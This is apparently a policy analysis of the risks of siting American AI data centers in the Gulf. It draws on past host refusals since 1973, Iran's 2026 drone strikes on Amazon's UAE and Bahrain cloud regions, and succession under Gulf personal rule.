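The UAE had other motives to act, which make the threat look more powerful than it was. From March 2022 to February 2024 the country was on an international watch list for weak controls on money laundering, and it had promised to combat sanctions evasion as part of its plan to get off the list. That gave it its own reason to remove a risky bank. It also wanted American AI chips, so the visiting officials may have had leverage that they would not have over a government that didn't want them.

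The UAE's compliance also had limits. In August 2025, only three months after the AI campus in Abu Dhabi was unveiled, Mohammed bin Zayed went to Moscow, where the UAE and Russia signed a trade agreement. He said he wanted to double trade within five years, Economy Middle East reports. In October the Russian finance minister said that the UAE remained Russia's key partner for cross-border payments, according to TASS's *Trade turnover between Russia, UAE growing to $6.6 bln in H1 2025* (2025). If Washington had made the chips conditional on less business with Russia, the condition was either secret or very loose.

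The UAE went much further against Iran in 2026. On August 18, after renewed Iranian missile fire, it announced a halt to all trade and financial transactions with Iran. The announcement came hours after President Trump spoke with Mohammed bin Zayed, according to The Levant Files' *More Bad News for Trump from the Iranian Front* (2026). However, the order left unclear whether it covered money routed through third countries. The Washington Institute's *Shutting Iran's Emirati Back Door to Banks and Supply Chains* welcomed the shift but argued that the UAE would need American help to stop illicit payments.

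An attack on its own territory changed the UAE's position more than four years of Western appeals over Ukraine did. Russia never attacked the Gulf states, and China would have strong reasons not to attack them.

### Where the comparison with China fails

China matters far more to the Gulf than Russia does. In 2024, trade with Russia made up about 0.8 percent of the UAE's total foreign trade, while goods trade with China made up about 7 percent. An Emirati bank could drop its Russian customers and lose little, but dropping its Chinese customers would hurt many of its other clients, who buy Chinese goods. Washington would also find it harder to carry out a threat to cut off banks that handled Chinese payments, because cutting off all of them would disrupt American trade too.

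China could punish a Gulf state for complying with Washington in ways that Russia could not. Russia needed Dubai after 2022 because it had lost access to Western finance, so it had little choice but to accept closed accounts and canceled licenses. China has more alternatives and is a major customer for Gulf oil and gas. A Gulf state hosting American data centers would have to weigh Chinese retaliation against American retaliation, a choice it largely avoided over Ukraine.

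The request would also differ in a way that favors the United States. In 2022 Washington wanted Gulf governments to pass sanctions and stop trade. In an AI confrontation it would mainly want them to leave the data centers alone. A cautious government that put off its decision would not have met the 2022 request, but it would meet this one, at least until Beijing demanded a shutdown.

But the dispute over Russia put no American property in the Gulf at risk. The host states could refuse to help, but they could not switch off anything the United States needed. Hosting American compute gives them that power, and secondary sanctions may work too slowly to stop them from using it. If a host disconnected the 100,000-chip site in the earlier example and took five weeks to give way, as the UAE did over MTS Bank, the American developer would lose 84 million chip-hours, or 39 percent of its planned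 training run.

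## When Gulf hosts refused American requests, from 1973 to 2026

Gulf rulers have often let the United States use their territory for one purpose while forbidding another. They have mostly chosen whichever answer seemed safer at the time, and the presence of American troops has not guaranteed their agreement. In 1973 Saudi Arabia made an American-owned oil company enforce an embargo that extended to US forces. In May 2026 it closed its bases and airspace to an American naval operation, which stopped within two days.

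### The oil embargo of 1973

In 1973 Exxon, Texaco, Mobil and Standard Oil of California (now Chevron) owned three-quarters of the Arabian American Oil Company, or Aramco, and the Saudi government owned the rest. Americans managed the company, which produced nearly all the kingdom's oil. That May, King Faisal warned the four companies that they could lose everything unless Washington changed its policy toward Israel. They passed the warning on, but American officials doubted that he would act on it.

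Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973, and the United States began flying weapons to Israel a week later. On October 20, the day after President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid for Israel, Saudi Arabia banned oil exports to the United States. The Saudi oil minister then told Aramco's American president that the company had to cut production, track where its cargoes went and keep them away from embargoed countries.

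The Saudi government also wanted to know how much of its oil reached American forces through refineries in other countries. Aramco's American owners supplied the figures, according to company records that a US Senate subcommittee later published, and the kingdom cut off that fuel too. The Pentagon had to use emergency powers to get fuel from American refiners. Some histories say that King Faisal quietly let oil reach the US Navy before the embargo ended in March 1974.

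The companies that owned Aramco argued that the kingdom would have stopped all exports if they had disobeyed. They also wanted to keep their place in Saudi Arabia, but they lost their ownership anyway. The Saudi government raised its share of Aramco to 60 percent in 1974 and finished buying the company in 1980. It paid the owners, who kept buying Saudi oil, and many American employees stayed.

### How far Aramco resembles American compute

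The 1973 oil embargo is a closer parallel to a crisis over compute than the nationalization of Aramco. Saudi Arabia controlled Aramco's exports while Americans still owned most of the company, because it could end their right to operate there. Amazon would face similar pressure if the Saudi government told it to stop serving the US military from its Saudi data centers or lose its license.

Gradual nationalization threatens chips less than it threatened oil fields. The Saudi government took about seven years to raise its stake in Aramco from a quarter to full ownership, and a chip that lasts five years would be worn out or obsolete by then. Buildings and grid connections would keep their value longer. At Stargate UAE there may be little left to nationalize, since the Emirati company G42 pays for the buildings and probably owns the chips.

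When Saudi Arabia restricted oil exports in 1973, the price roughly quadrupled within months, so the kingdom earned more while selling less. A host that disconnected a data center would not have this financial incentive, because it would lose the rent and earn nothing from the unused computing time.

The American owners of a data center can also withhold encryption keys from abroad, a defense that Aramco's owners lacked. That would not help if the host only wanted to shut the site down.

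### American troops in Saudi Arabia and the move to Qatar

Before 1990 Saudi Arabia preferred American forces to stay out of sight, at sea or in other countries. That changed after Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2 of that year. Four days later Defense Secretary Dick Cheney flew to Jeddah, showed King Fahd satellite pictures of Iraqi forces and promised that American troops would leave when the king asked. Fahd agreed at that meeting to accept the troops, and more than 500,000 eventually came to the region.

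Several thousand American troops stayed in Saudi Arabia after the 1991 Gulf War, mostly to patrol the skies over southern Iraq, and Saudi leaders limited their operations. In June 1996 a truck bomb killed 19 American airmen at Khobar, in the east of the country. The United States then moved its forces to a remote desert base, later known as Prince Sultan Air Base, to make them less visible and vulnerable, according to *Access Granted*, a study of American base access since 1945 by the think tank RAND (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh, 2016). When Washington wanted to strike Iraq later that year, every neighboring state withheld its bases. Riyadh also refused to let bombers take off from Saudi bases for the strikes on Iraq in December 1998.

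Saudi Arabia publicly refused to take part in the invasion of Iraq in 2003. American officials later told reporters that it had secretly let the United States direct the air war from Prince Sultan Air Base and send special forces across the border. American forces began leaving Saudi Arabia that April, according to a commentary in Small Wars Journal, and the air command center moved to Al Udeid in Qatar. Qatar had built that base at its own expense in the 1990s, partly to attract American protection. About 10,000 American troops worked there before the 2026 war, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Rising U.S. Casualties in the Iran War Should Force a Rethink*.

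The United States could leave Prince Sultan Air Base quickly because it had a second command center ready in a neighboring country, but a company that lost a large AI site would not have a comparable one ready to replace it.

### Promises and changes of course in the 2026 war

Before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, Gulf governments said they would not let anyone use their bases or airspace for attacks. They kept at least part of that promise. Gause (2026) writes in *American Bases in the Gulf* that all of them refused to let American forces launch attacks on Iran from their facilities but allowed other uses, such as refueling. Refueling can still directly support an attack, since a bomber that refuels over Saudi Arabia may bomb Iran an hour later.

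Iran still attacked the UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Bahrain on the first day and Oman and Saudi Arabia on the second, according to Axios' *UAE considers striking Iranian missile sites as regional war spreads*. Iran publicly justified the attacks by citing the presence of American bases, political scientist Andrew Leber told the Carnegie Endowment in March. Gause doubts that the bases were the real reason. Iran also struck hotels, civilian airports and a desalination plant, and it wanted to damage the world economy until Washington stopped. If Gause is right, a host that restricts American forces should not expect to be spared.

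The UAE changed course most sharply. In the first days of the war, a source familiar with Emirati policy told Axios that the country had "not been involved in the war in any way". Iran had by then fired 186 ballistic missiles and 812 drones at the UAE. According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, the UAE went on to carry out dozens of air strikes on Iran, starting in the early days of the war and continuing until the day after the April ceasefire was announced. The United States and Israel supplied intelligence, and the targets included an oil refinery on Lavan island and a petrochemical complex at Asaluyeh.

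The Emirati contribution was largely symbolic compared with more than 20,000 American and Israeli strikes, but it was still risky because Iran could retaliate across the Gulf within minutes. RUSI's *Iran War Grew UAE–Israel Security Ties* (2026) links the UAE's harder position to the intensity of Iran's attacks and describes how its security ties with Israel had grown since 2020. But by May even the UAE had softened its position, and its president was among the leaders who urged President Trump to make peace.

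Saudi Arabia's part is less clear. To Vima reports that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman refused to join coordinated military action and his government complained to Washington about the Emirati strikes. A later Wall Street Journal report, summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Bahrain, Kuwait secretly sent fighter jets to strike Iran this month*, says the kingdom did join the UAE in strikes early in the war and was reassessing its position by July. Both could be true if the Saudis struck briefly and then stopped. The same report says Kuwait and Bahrain secretly bombed Iranian drone and missile stores in July, with Emirati intelligence and air cover, while Qatar and Oman showed little willingness to confront Iran.

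### Project Freedom

On May 3, during the ceasefire, Trump announced on social media that American forces would guide stranded merchant ships out through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had effectively closed. The operation, which the Pentagon called Project Freedom, began the next day and needed aircraft to protect the ships from Iranian attack.

Saudi Arabia told Washington that those aircraft could not fly from Prince Sultan Air Base or cross Saudi airspace. This was so damaging because on some routes American aircraft must cross a particular country's airspace, according to bne IntelliNews' *Saudi Arabia denied US access to bases* (2026), which summarizes an NBC News report. Trump called the crown prince but could not change his mind. Two American-flagged ships had passed through the strait when Trump paused the operation on May 5.

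The Saudis feared that helping the American naval operation in Hormuz would make them a target and restart the war, according to Ynet's *Saudi pressed Trump to halt naval Hormuz mission* (2026), which draws on the New York Times. AFP's *Saudi banned US use of bases, airspace for Hormuz operation* (2026) also quotes a Saudi source saying that the operation "would not work". The Saudis' fear was reasonable, because Iran attacked the Emirati oil port of Fujairah after the operation began.

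Officials and news organizations disagree about several important details.

| Question | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Did Washington consult its partners? | The White House says it notified them in advance | American officials say it had not consulted the Saudis |
| Why did the operation stop? | Trump cited a request from Pakistan and other countries | American officials cite the Saudi refusal |
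| How much access did Riyadh withdraw? | Saudi sources say only access for this operation | NBC says Trump paused the operation to regain access to the airspace |
| Did Kuwait refuse too? | NBC's account names only Saudi Arabia | Several reports say that Kuwait also closed its bases |
| Why did access return? | New Lines says it followed a call between the leaders | The Wall Street Journal says Washington threatened to withhold interceptors |

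Trump's explanation, quoted in Jewish Insider's *Saudi Arabia denied U.S. use of airbases for Project Freedom* (2026), is probably incomplete. Pakistan was mediating and may well have asked for a pause, but both Saudi and American sources confirm that Saudi Arabia refused the use of its airbases.

The evidence on Kuwait is thinner. Middle East Eye's *Saudi Arabia, Kuwait cut US base, airspace access* cites a report by the news site Drop Site that an American official had confirmed a Kuwaiti ban covering bases and airspace. New Lines Magazine's *How Allies Learned To Say No to Trump* (2026) mentions only the bases. Better support comes from a Wall Street Journal report of May 7 that Saudi Arabia and Kuwait had lifted their restrictions, which TRT World's *US weighs reviving Hormuz 'Project Freedom'* attributes to American and Saudi officials. Kuwait had presumably restricted some access, but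 public reports do not establish how much.

The dispute over how much access Saudi Arabia withdrew may be partly about definitions. The same tanker aircraft can refuel a jet escorting ships or one defending Riyadh, so banning one operation can disrupt many others. American commanders might then describe a narrow Saudi ban as a general loss of access.

The accounts differ most on who gave way. The New York Times reported that the crown prince held firm and Washington shut the operation down. The Wall Street Journal, as summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *US, Saudi Arabia clashed during Iran war over Operation Project Freedom*, reported that the White House threatened to withhold the interceptors that protected Saudi Arabia from Iranian missiles, and that Riyadh backed down. Magid (2026), in *US said weighing pulling troops from Saudi Arabia*, adds that the operation then resumed covertly.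 These accounts could all be true if Riyadh refused until the public operation had stopped and then, under pressure, tolerated a covert one. If the threat was made, it is the clearest known case of Washington using interceptors as leverage over a host.

Saudi Arabia does not seem to have suffered much for refusing. American officials said in July that they might move some forces from the kingdom to countries that had helped more, but in September Washington approved the sale of 48 F-35s to the Saudis. The UAE, which had fought, got easier chip rules in July. A Saudi or Emirati official comparing the two cases would conclude that helping Washington brings some reward and that refusing brings little lasting penalty.

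The American presence may also shrink for other reasons. Iran has damaged bases in several countries, and the war has used up half to two-thirds of the American stock of certain interceptors, according to AGSI's *U.S. Bases in the Gulf Have Lost Their Sanctuary* (2026). Washington is considering moving and reducing its forces, according to Arab News' *Could the US pull its forces from the Gulf?* (2026). Fighting was continuing on November 18, when Iran attacked a base in Kuwait, and Bahrain intercepted its third Iranian attack in a week (Alashray, *Iran attacks US bases in Gulf countries despite diplomatic efforts*, 2026). A withdrawal would give Iran less reason to fire missiles at the host countries, but it might also leave them with fewer American interceptors.

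### What predicted the answer

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that host governments worldwide fully approved 90 percent of formal American requests to use their territory or airspace for a particular operation. That figure somewhat overstates hosts' willingness, because American officials sometimes do not ask when they expect a refusal. Saudi Arabia is also less reliable than the average suggests. It is the only country that appears twice on the study's list of hosts that have evicted American forces.

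The table compares six decisions by the conditions that might have predicted them. The entries are judgments based on the public record, and the last two rows cover the 2026 war.

| American use | Consultation beforehand | Retaliation the host feared | Danger to the ruler | Visibility at home | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi oil, 1973 | Washington ignored Saudi warnings | Arab anger | Seeming to side with Israel | High | Refused |
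| Troops in Saudi Arabia, 1990 | In person | Iraqi invasion if it refused | Losing the country | High | Allowed |
| Strikes on Iraq, 1996 | Unclear | Iraqi reprisals | Unrest after the Khobar bombing | High | Refused |
| Invasion of Iraq, 2003 | Months of talks | Terrorism | Public anger | High, except for secret help | Refused in public, partly allowed in secret |
| Attacks on Iran, February | Hosts had no say in starting the war | Iranian missiles | Being drawn into the war | High for strikes, low for refueling | Strikes refused, refueling allowed |
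| Project Freedom, May | None, by most accounts | Iranian missiles | A renewed war | High, after Trump's post | Refused, then apparently allowed in secret |

Fear of retaliation best explains the refusals, but it does not always lead to one. Fahd accepted American troops because an Iraqi invasion seemed more dangerous than their presence. The UAE joined the air campaign after Iran had fired hundreds of missiles and drones at it, when staying out no longer offered much safety. A host that the enemy has not yet attacked has more to lose by helping.

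This may also explain why hosts in the RAND study refused permission for limited strikes more often than for major wars. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh attribute the difference to greater fear of reprisals. A limited strike leaves the enemy in power next door, with its weapons and a reason for revenge. Project Freedom had the same drawback. American pressure on China would have it too, since no Gulf ruler could expect that pressure to remove the Chinese government or end China's importance as a customer.

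Danger to the ruler is harder to separate from danger to the country. *Greater Conflict-Phase Access to Asia* (Frederick, Gunness and colleagues, 2023) lists five questions that leaders are likely to ask before granting access in wartime, and the first is whether it would affect their own political survival. Public anger pushed Saudi rulers toward refusing in 1973 and 2003, but Iraq's invasion of Kuwait pushed the king toward agreeing in 1990. A data center arouses less public anger than foreign soldiers do, unless people believe it is helping to kill Arabs or Muslims.

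Consulting a host beforehand seems to affect how it refuses more than whether it refuses. In 2003, months of talks did not win open Saudi support, but they allowed for secret help. In May 2026, the refusal came after the operation was already public, and it surprised American commanders. Frederick and colleagues recommend discussing likely requests in advance but expect such policies to make only a limited difference.

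Visibility also affects how Gulf governments respond. They have repeatedly helped in secret while refusing or staying silent in public. According to New Lines Magazine, American allies now make refusals sound procedural, as Italy did when it said that a request to land warplanes in Sicily had come too late. A Gulf host could make similar procedural excuses for delays at a data center.

Permanent bases did not make hosts more likely to agree to American requests, according to the RAND study. In 1986 the United States had several air bases in Spain but could not use them to strike Libya. Its bombers had to fly from Britain around France and Spain, a 13-hour mission. Owning a data center in Abu Dhabi might not help an American company either if the host objected to how the company used it.

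These six decisions are too few to show how likely a Gulf host is to interfere with American data centers, and they are not a representative sample, because most are famous for having gone wrong. An air operation also needs the host's permission, whereas a data center keeps running unless someone interferes. The 1973 embargo is the closest match in that respect, because the host had to stop an American business that was already operating.

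### How a host could restrict some uses of compute

A Gulf government could allow an American data center to serve ordinary customers while forbidding military work or the training of new models. Such a rule would be harder to enforce than a flight ban, because air traffic controllers can see each aircraft, while from outside a data center the host can see only how much power it uses and how much encrypted data passes through its cables. Even if the host cut the site's power by half, an American operator could drop the ordinary customers and keep the forbidden work running.

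To refuse particular jobs or customers, the host would need information from inside the data center. At a site that G42 operates, the company could refuse them itself. At an American-operated site, the host would have to demand records from the operator, much as Saudi Arabia got its figures on military fuel from Aramco's owners. The operator could give false answers, but if the host found out, it might close the whole site.

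If a host forbids one use of a data center, the American developer using it may lose very little, because it can rearrange its work. Suppose the developer has a million chips, 100,000 of them in the Gulf, and uses 30 percent of the total to serve customers. If the host forbids research, the developer can use all its Gulf chips to serve customers and do all its research at home. It loses only the time needed to move the work, though some customers may get slower answers.

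The same restriction would hold the developer back during a takeoff, when research might take 95 percent of its chips. Serving customers would then occupy only 50,000 chips, half the number at the Gulf site. The developer could rent the other half to companies for permitted work, but it couldn't use those chips for its own research just when research was most valuable.

The Saudi restrictions of May 2026 lasted about three days. If a host stopped the 100,000-chip training run from the earlier example for three days, the developer would lose 7.2 million chip-hours, about 3 percent of the planned run. The developer could tolerate that loss once, but a host could stop the run again. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh found that governments often change their permissions during an operation. During the American intervention in Lebanon in 1958, Greece first allowed flights, then banned them, and finally allowed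 some again.

Before a crisis, the developer and the host should therefore agree in writing what the site may be used for, who can inspect that use, and how much notice the host must give before changing the rules. The agreement would not bind a frightened ruler, but it would give the developer time to move any work the new rules forbade. Washington would also have to avoid repeating its mistake over Project Freedom. If a president announced on social media that data centers in Abu Dhabi were helping to defeat China, the UAE would have to answer Beijing in public.

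## Iran's attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026

Iranian drones damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain at the start of March 2026, and Amazon's cloud services in both countries were still disrupted in mid-November. Neither host government had withheld anything from Amazon. The attacks showed that American companies face a trade-off. A host that sides openly with Washington is less likely than a neutral one to cut off their computing, but more likely to have it bombed. In 2026, however, staying out of the war gave Gulf states little protection.

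### What Iran hit and what it only claimed

The first drone struck an Amazon data center in the UAE at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, according to the customer status log of Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2026). A second Emirati site and one in Bahrain failed the next morning. AWS at first said only that "objects" had hit a building. It then confirmed that drones had "directly struck" both Emirati sites and that a nearby strike had damaged the one in Bahrain, as Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported.

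Some accounts date all three failures to March 1, which is correct in Pacific time, the time zone Amazon uses. The table separates the confirmed damage from Iran's later threats and claims.

| Date | What Iran did or claimed | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 1–2 | Drone strikes on Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Amazon confirms damage at three sites |
| March 31 | Named 18 companies as targets | None needed, since the threat was public |
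| April 2 | Claimed strikes on Oracle in Dubai and Amazon in Bahrain | No known confirmation from Oracle; more of Amazon's Bahrain service failed that month |
| April | Published a video threatening Stargate UAE | No known strike on the site |
| July | Claimed to have destroyed Amazon's Bahrain site | No confirmation from Amazon |

The March 31 threat came from the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The IRGC accused the 18 companies of supplying targeting data for assassinations of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). The list included Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, but also Boeing, JP Morgan and the Emirati company G42, so Emirati ownership would not keep a data center off Iran's target list.

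The April claim about Bahrain is at least partly credible. AWS later disclosed that it had lost a second part of its Bahrain service that month, although it gave neither the day nor the cause. In July, the IRGC said it had hit the Bahrain site in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished Iranian nuclear plant, according to W.Media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026). This claim is harder to test because the Bahrain service had been unavailable since April, so another strike would not have caused a visible outage.

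The April video showed a map of Stargate UAE's supposed location and included the warning "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war, according to two sources cited by The Straits Times. A missile aimed at the base could damage the data center, though the base's air defenses might also protect it.

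### Why Iran chose data centers

*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran hit the Emirati sites deliberately, because it had struck other Gulf targets fairly precisely and a data center is a large target. RUSI suggests three motives: to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, disrupt ordinary life, and hurt or learn about American military computing.

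The military motive has some basis. According to Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, the US military runs some of its work on AWS, and several news organizations reported that it used Anthropic's AI model Claude during the strikes on Iran. Nobody has shown that the Gulf sites handled any of this work. An Air Force contractor quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* said the more sensitive government work stays in the United States, though other contractor data might have been affected.

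Under the laws of war, military use can make a commercial data center a lawful target if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. A host country could cite this as a reason to forbid military work on its territory. But RUSI points out that cloud companies do not publish where each customer's work runs, so an attacker could not verify the ban and might strike anyway.

### How two drones disabled a cloud region

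AWS divides its cloud into regions, such as the UAE, and each region into availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections. The UAE region has three zones, far enough apart that a fire or flood in one should not affect the others.

In a simplified version of this design, a customer stores a two-gigabyte file. The cloud puts the first gigabyte in zone 1, the second in zone 2, and a mathematical combination of the two in zone 3. The cloud can rebuild the whole file from any two zones while storing only three gigabytes in total. If two zones fail, the file is unavailable. To keep the file available even then, each zone would need a complete copy, which would take six gigabytes in total.

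Keeping programs running also requires spare capacity. For three equally busy zones to cope with the loss of one, each can normally use no more than two-thirds of its machines. To cope with the loss of two, each could use only a third, and customers would have to pay for the idle two-thirds.

The design makes sense as protection against accidents. If each zone had an independent 1 percent chance of a long failure each year, two or more would fail in the same year about once in 3,300 years. But failures caused by an attack are not independent, because an enemy that can hit one zone can usually hit another.

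According to the AWS log, Amazon's main storage service kept working normally after the first strike, and customers who had spread their programs across zones stayed online. The remaining zones became busier, and some customers had to wait for new machines. When a second zone failed the next morning, nobody could start a new machine anywhere in the region, and many attempts to save or retrieve files failed. The third zone was undamaged, but some of its services depended on the other two. The failure also disrupted the control panel that customers needed to move their work elsewhere.

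The outage spread to several large Emirati banks, the ride-hailing company Careem and the payments companies Hubpay and Alaan, according to Tom's Hardware. The AWS log also lists Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's customers use AI models.

### Why the outage lasted for months

The first strike started a fire, and the fire department cut off both the outside power supply and the backup generators while fighting it. AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on. Local officials had a good reason for the shutdown, but it shows how completely a host government controls a site's power. A government that wanted to disconnect an American tenant could use a safety order after a nearby explosion as a convincing excuse.

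In some places, water used to fight the fires damaged equipment that the drones had missed. Repair crews had to restore cooling and power systems while the country was still under attack.

On March 1, Amazon expected recovery to take hours, and on March 2, at least a day. On April 30, it said restoring normal service would take several months. On September 15, it said it could not recover data stored only in the first UAE zone or only in Bahrain, where the damage had spread to more than one zone.

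AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE and will give its next update on Bahrain in early 2027. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most customers had resumed work in other countries by September, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers who had kept a copy abroad could recover even if every zone in the country failed. RUSI notes that this weakens the argument for laws requiring data to stay within one country.

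An AI developer would find it harder to recover from such a strike than a bank did. A bank can run its programs on a modest number of ordinary servers in Europe. A developer that kept a checkpoint abroad would still have its model, but it would need tens of thousands of specialized chips to continue training. A large training run usually depends on fast connections among chips at one site, so there is usually no spare zone that can take over. At $50,000 per chip, a site with 100,000 chips contains about $5 billion of hardware. If a fire destroyed half of it, the developer might wait many months for replacements.

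### How the UAE and American companies responded

The UAE began reviewing its AI plans soon after the attacks started. Sources cited by The Straits Times said the five-gigawatt campus planned for 26 square kilometers in Abu Dhabi will probably become a network of data centers across the country. Some may be underground, and officials are considering tunnels inside mountains for the most sensitive data, including the military's. The designs also include interceptors, electronic jamming equipment and extra backup power and cooling.

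The plan is not final. Reuters, which first reported it, could not determine how close officials were to a decision or what the changes would cost. G42 said that work was going ahead as planned and that it continually reviewed the details.

Splitting the campus across several sites would make it harder to destroy. On a single site, one hit on a shared power station or substation could stop several buildings, whereas an enemy would have to hit ten separate 500-megawatt sites to stop the same capacity. But the UAE would have to defend ten places with a limited supply of interceptors. A company training one model across two sites would need very fast cables between them, which would become targets too.

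Building underground protects the servers better than the equipment that keeps them running. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the cooling system has to release into the open air. Generators also need outside air and an exhaust. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, warned after the March strikes that an attacker could take a site fully offline by disabling some of its chillers, Kahn reports. The extra cooling systems in the Emirati plan would reduce this risk, especially if engineers placed them far apart.

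Putting Emirati military data in the same facilities as American AI might give the government a stronger reason to defend those sites, but it would also make them more legitimate military targets.

Hardening and dispersing the Gulf's data centers does not protect their international connections. Seventeen undersea cables pass through the Red Sea, and others run through the Strait of Hormuz. If an enemy cut enough of them, the data centers might keep running but would have trouble serving customers abroad. Training runs could continue for longer because they need less contact with the outside world.

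The attacks do not seem to have deterred investors. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi in November on energy, investment and government use of AI, and that Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The first two campus buildings were complete by December 8. On December 7, MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026) reported a framework agreement for another site, though such an agreement does not guarantee construction.

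These decisions show that companies still consider the Gulf worth the risk, but they could have reached the same decisions even if the risk were large. OpenAI, for example, had already committed to Stargate UAE and may need Gulf money wherever it builds.

### Does a loyal host attract more attacks?

The trade-off depends on how likely each kind of interruption is and how long it lasts. Suppose a crisis lasts 90 days. An attack on the first day would stop a site for all 90 days, while a refusal by the host would stop it for 35 days, about as long as the UAE took to act on the Russian bank MTS. The probabilities below are invented to show how the calculation works.

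| Host | Chance of attack | Chance of refusal | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with Washington | 20% | 5% | 20 days |
| Neutral, and the enemy respects it | 5% | 20% | 12 days |
| Neutral, but the enemy mostly ignores it | 15% | 20% | 21 days |

For the first host, the average loss is 20 percent of 90 days plus 5 percent of 35 days, or about 20 days. The neutral host is the better choice only if its neutrality greatly reduces the chance of attack. The calculation also leaves out the theft of model weights, which could harm a developer more than either interruption. Such a theft could result from a host's cooperation with China, but not from a missile strike.

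Neutrality seems to have offered little protection from Iran in 2026. Iranian drones hit the Amazon sites while the UAE still described itself as uninvolved in the war. Iran also attacked Oman, which showed little willingness to confront it. Iran appears to have chosen the data centers largely because an American company owned them, which a host country's neutrality does not change.

The evidence is limited because no Gulf host was fully neutral (all have American forces on their territory) and Amazon's Saudi region had not yet opened. The UAE later joined the air campaign against Iran, but no known strike on a data center there followed, so it is unclear from its case whether taking sides made such attacks more likely.

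The two risks can also affect each other. A threat to bomb a data center gives its host a reason to close it. That may have been one purpose of the Stargate video, but if so, the threat failed, because construction continued. An actual attack can instead push the host toward Washington, as happened with the UAE. An enemy that wants the computers off might therefore achieve more with a believable threat than with an attack.

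### Would China attack too?

China could reach the Gulf with missiles fired from its own territory. The western Chinese city of Kashgar is about 2,600 kilometers from Abu Dhabi, and China's DF-26 missile has a range of around 4,000 kilometers. China could also use cyberattacks or cut undersea cables, which would be easier to deny.

But China would risk much more by attacking than Iran did, because Iran was already at war and under heavy sanctions. An attack would endanger the hundreds of thousands of Chinese citizens who live in the UAE, China's port terminal near Abu Dhabi, Alibaba's data centers in Dubai and a large part of China's oil supply. The DF-26 missile can also carry a nuclear warhead, so the United States might mistake a conventional launch for the start of a nuclear attack.

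A Chinese leader who had decided to destroy American computing might still prefer a target in Abu Dhabi to one in Texas. Hitting a foreign country would be less likely to bring American retaliation against the Chinese mainland, especially if the strike killed no Americans. For now, however, losing the first two Stargate buildings would barely slow the United States, because they would hold only a small fraction of American computing power. China would have more reason to strike if one developer came to depend on the Gulf for a leading model, or if Beijing believed it was only months from losing the AI race for good.

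Instead of attacking the data centers openly, Beijing could help Iran attack them. Washington says Chinese companies have already supplied satellite images that Iran used against American forces, and Iran has its own reasons to hit American technology. Iranian strikes would put less of China's trade at risk than an open Chinese attack, and Beijing could deny responsibility. But Beijing would have less control over the result, and Iranian missiles could hit Chinese property or stop Gulf oil exports.

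Persuading the host to disconnect the site would be easier for China than any of these attacks, so the host's refusal is a larger part of the risk in a confrontation with China than it was in the war with Iran. Chinese missiles would still matter, because Gulf rulers have most often refused American requests when they feared retaliation. Air defenses and underground halls might also make refusal less likely, since a ruler who expects the country to survive an attack has less reason to give in to a threat.

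## What personal rule and succession mean for long contracts

The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar are under personal rule, in which a ruler and his close relatives make the decisions and few institutions can bind them. A fifteen-year data center contract may therefore outlast the man who approved it. Past successions in the Gulf have changed foreign policy abruptly but seem to have left most American contracts in place. The United States has also been an unsteady partner, rewriting its rules on selling chips to the Gulf at least four times between 2023 and 2026.

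### Who gives the orders

Mohammed bin Zayed, the UAE's president, shares the main posts with his brothers. Sheikh Abdullah is foreign minister, Sheikh Mansour is vice president and Sheikh Tahnoon is national security adviser.

Sheikh Tahnoon also oversees most of the country's AI business and much of its money. Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?* (2026) lists him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and overseer of G42, the AI investor MGX, the conglomerate IHC, First Abu Dhabi Bank and ADIA, the emirate's largest sovereign fund. It also lists the state investor ADQ, but that seems out of date, because Abu Dhabi put ADQ under a fund chaired by the president's son Khaled in January 2026.

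If the Emirati president considered disconnecting an American tenant, he would probably ask his brother, Sheikh Tahnoon, for advice. Tahnoon chairs the company that would lose the rent, so he would have a reason to argue against it. But if the brothers agreed to do it, nobody outside the family could stop them.

Washington also depends on its relationship with Sheikh Tahnoon. In June 2024, the CIA officer who had assessed G42 took a private flight to Washington with him, according to Outlook India. Such access helps the two sides reach agreements quickly, but much of it could disappear if the sheikh lost his posts.

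In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman holds most of the equivalent positions. He is prime minister, runs foreign policy for his father, King Salman, and chairs both Humain and the sovereign wealth fund that owns it. In Qatar the emir, Tamim bin Hamad Al Thani, makes the final decisions, and his prime minister is also foreign minister. The AI company Qai belongs to Qatar's sovereign fund, whose board the emir appoints.

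| State | Who rules in practice | Who would pass an order to the state's AI company | Who comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Mohammed bin Zayed, 65 | Sheikh Tahnoon, then G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao | His son Khaled, 44, crown prince of Abu Dhabi |
| Saudi Arabia | Mohammed bin Salman, 41 | Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin | He is heir to King Salman, 90, and has no named heir himself |
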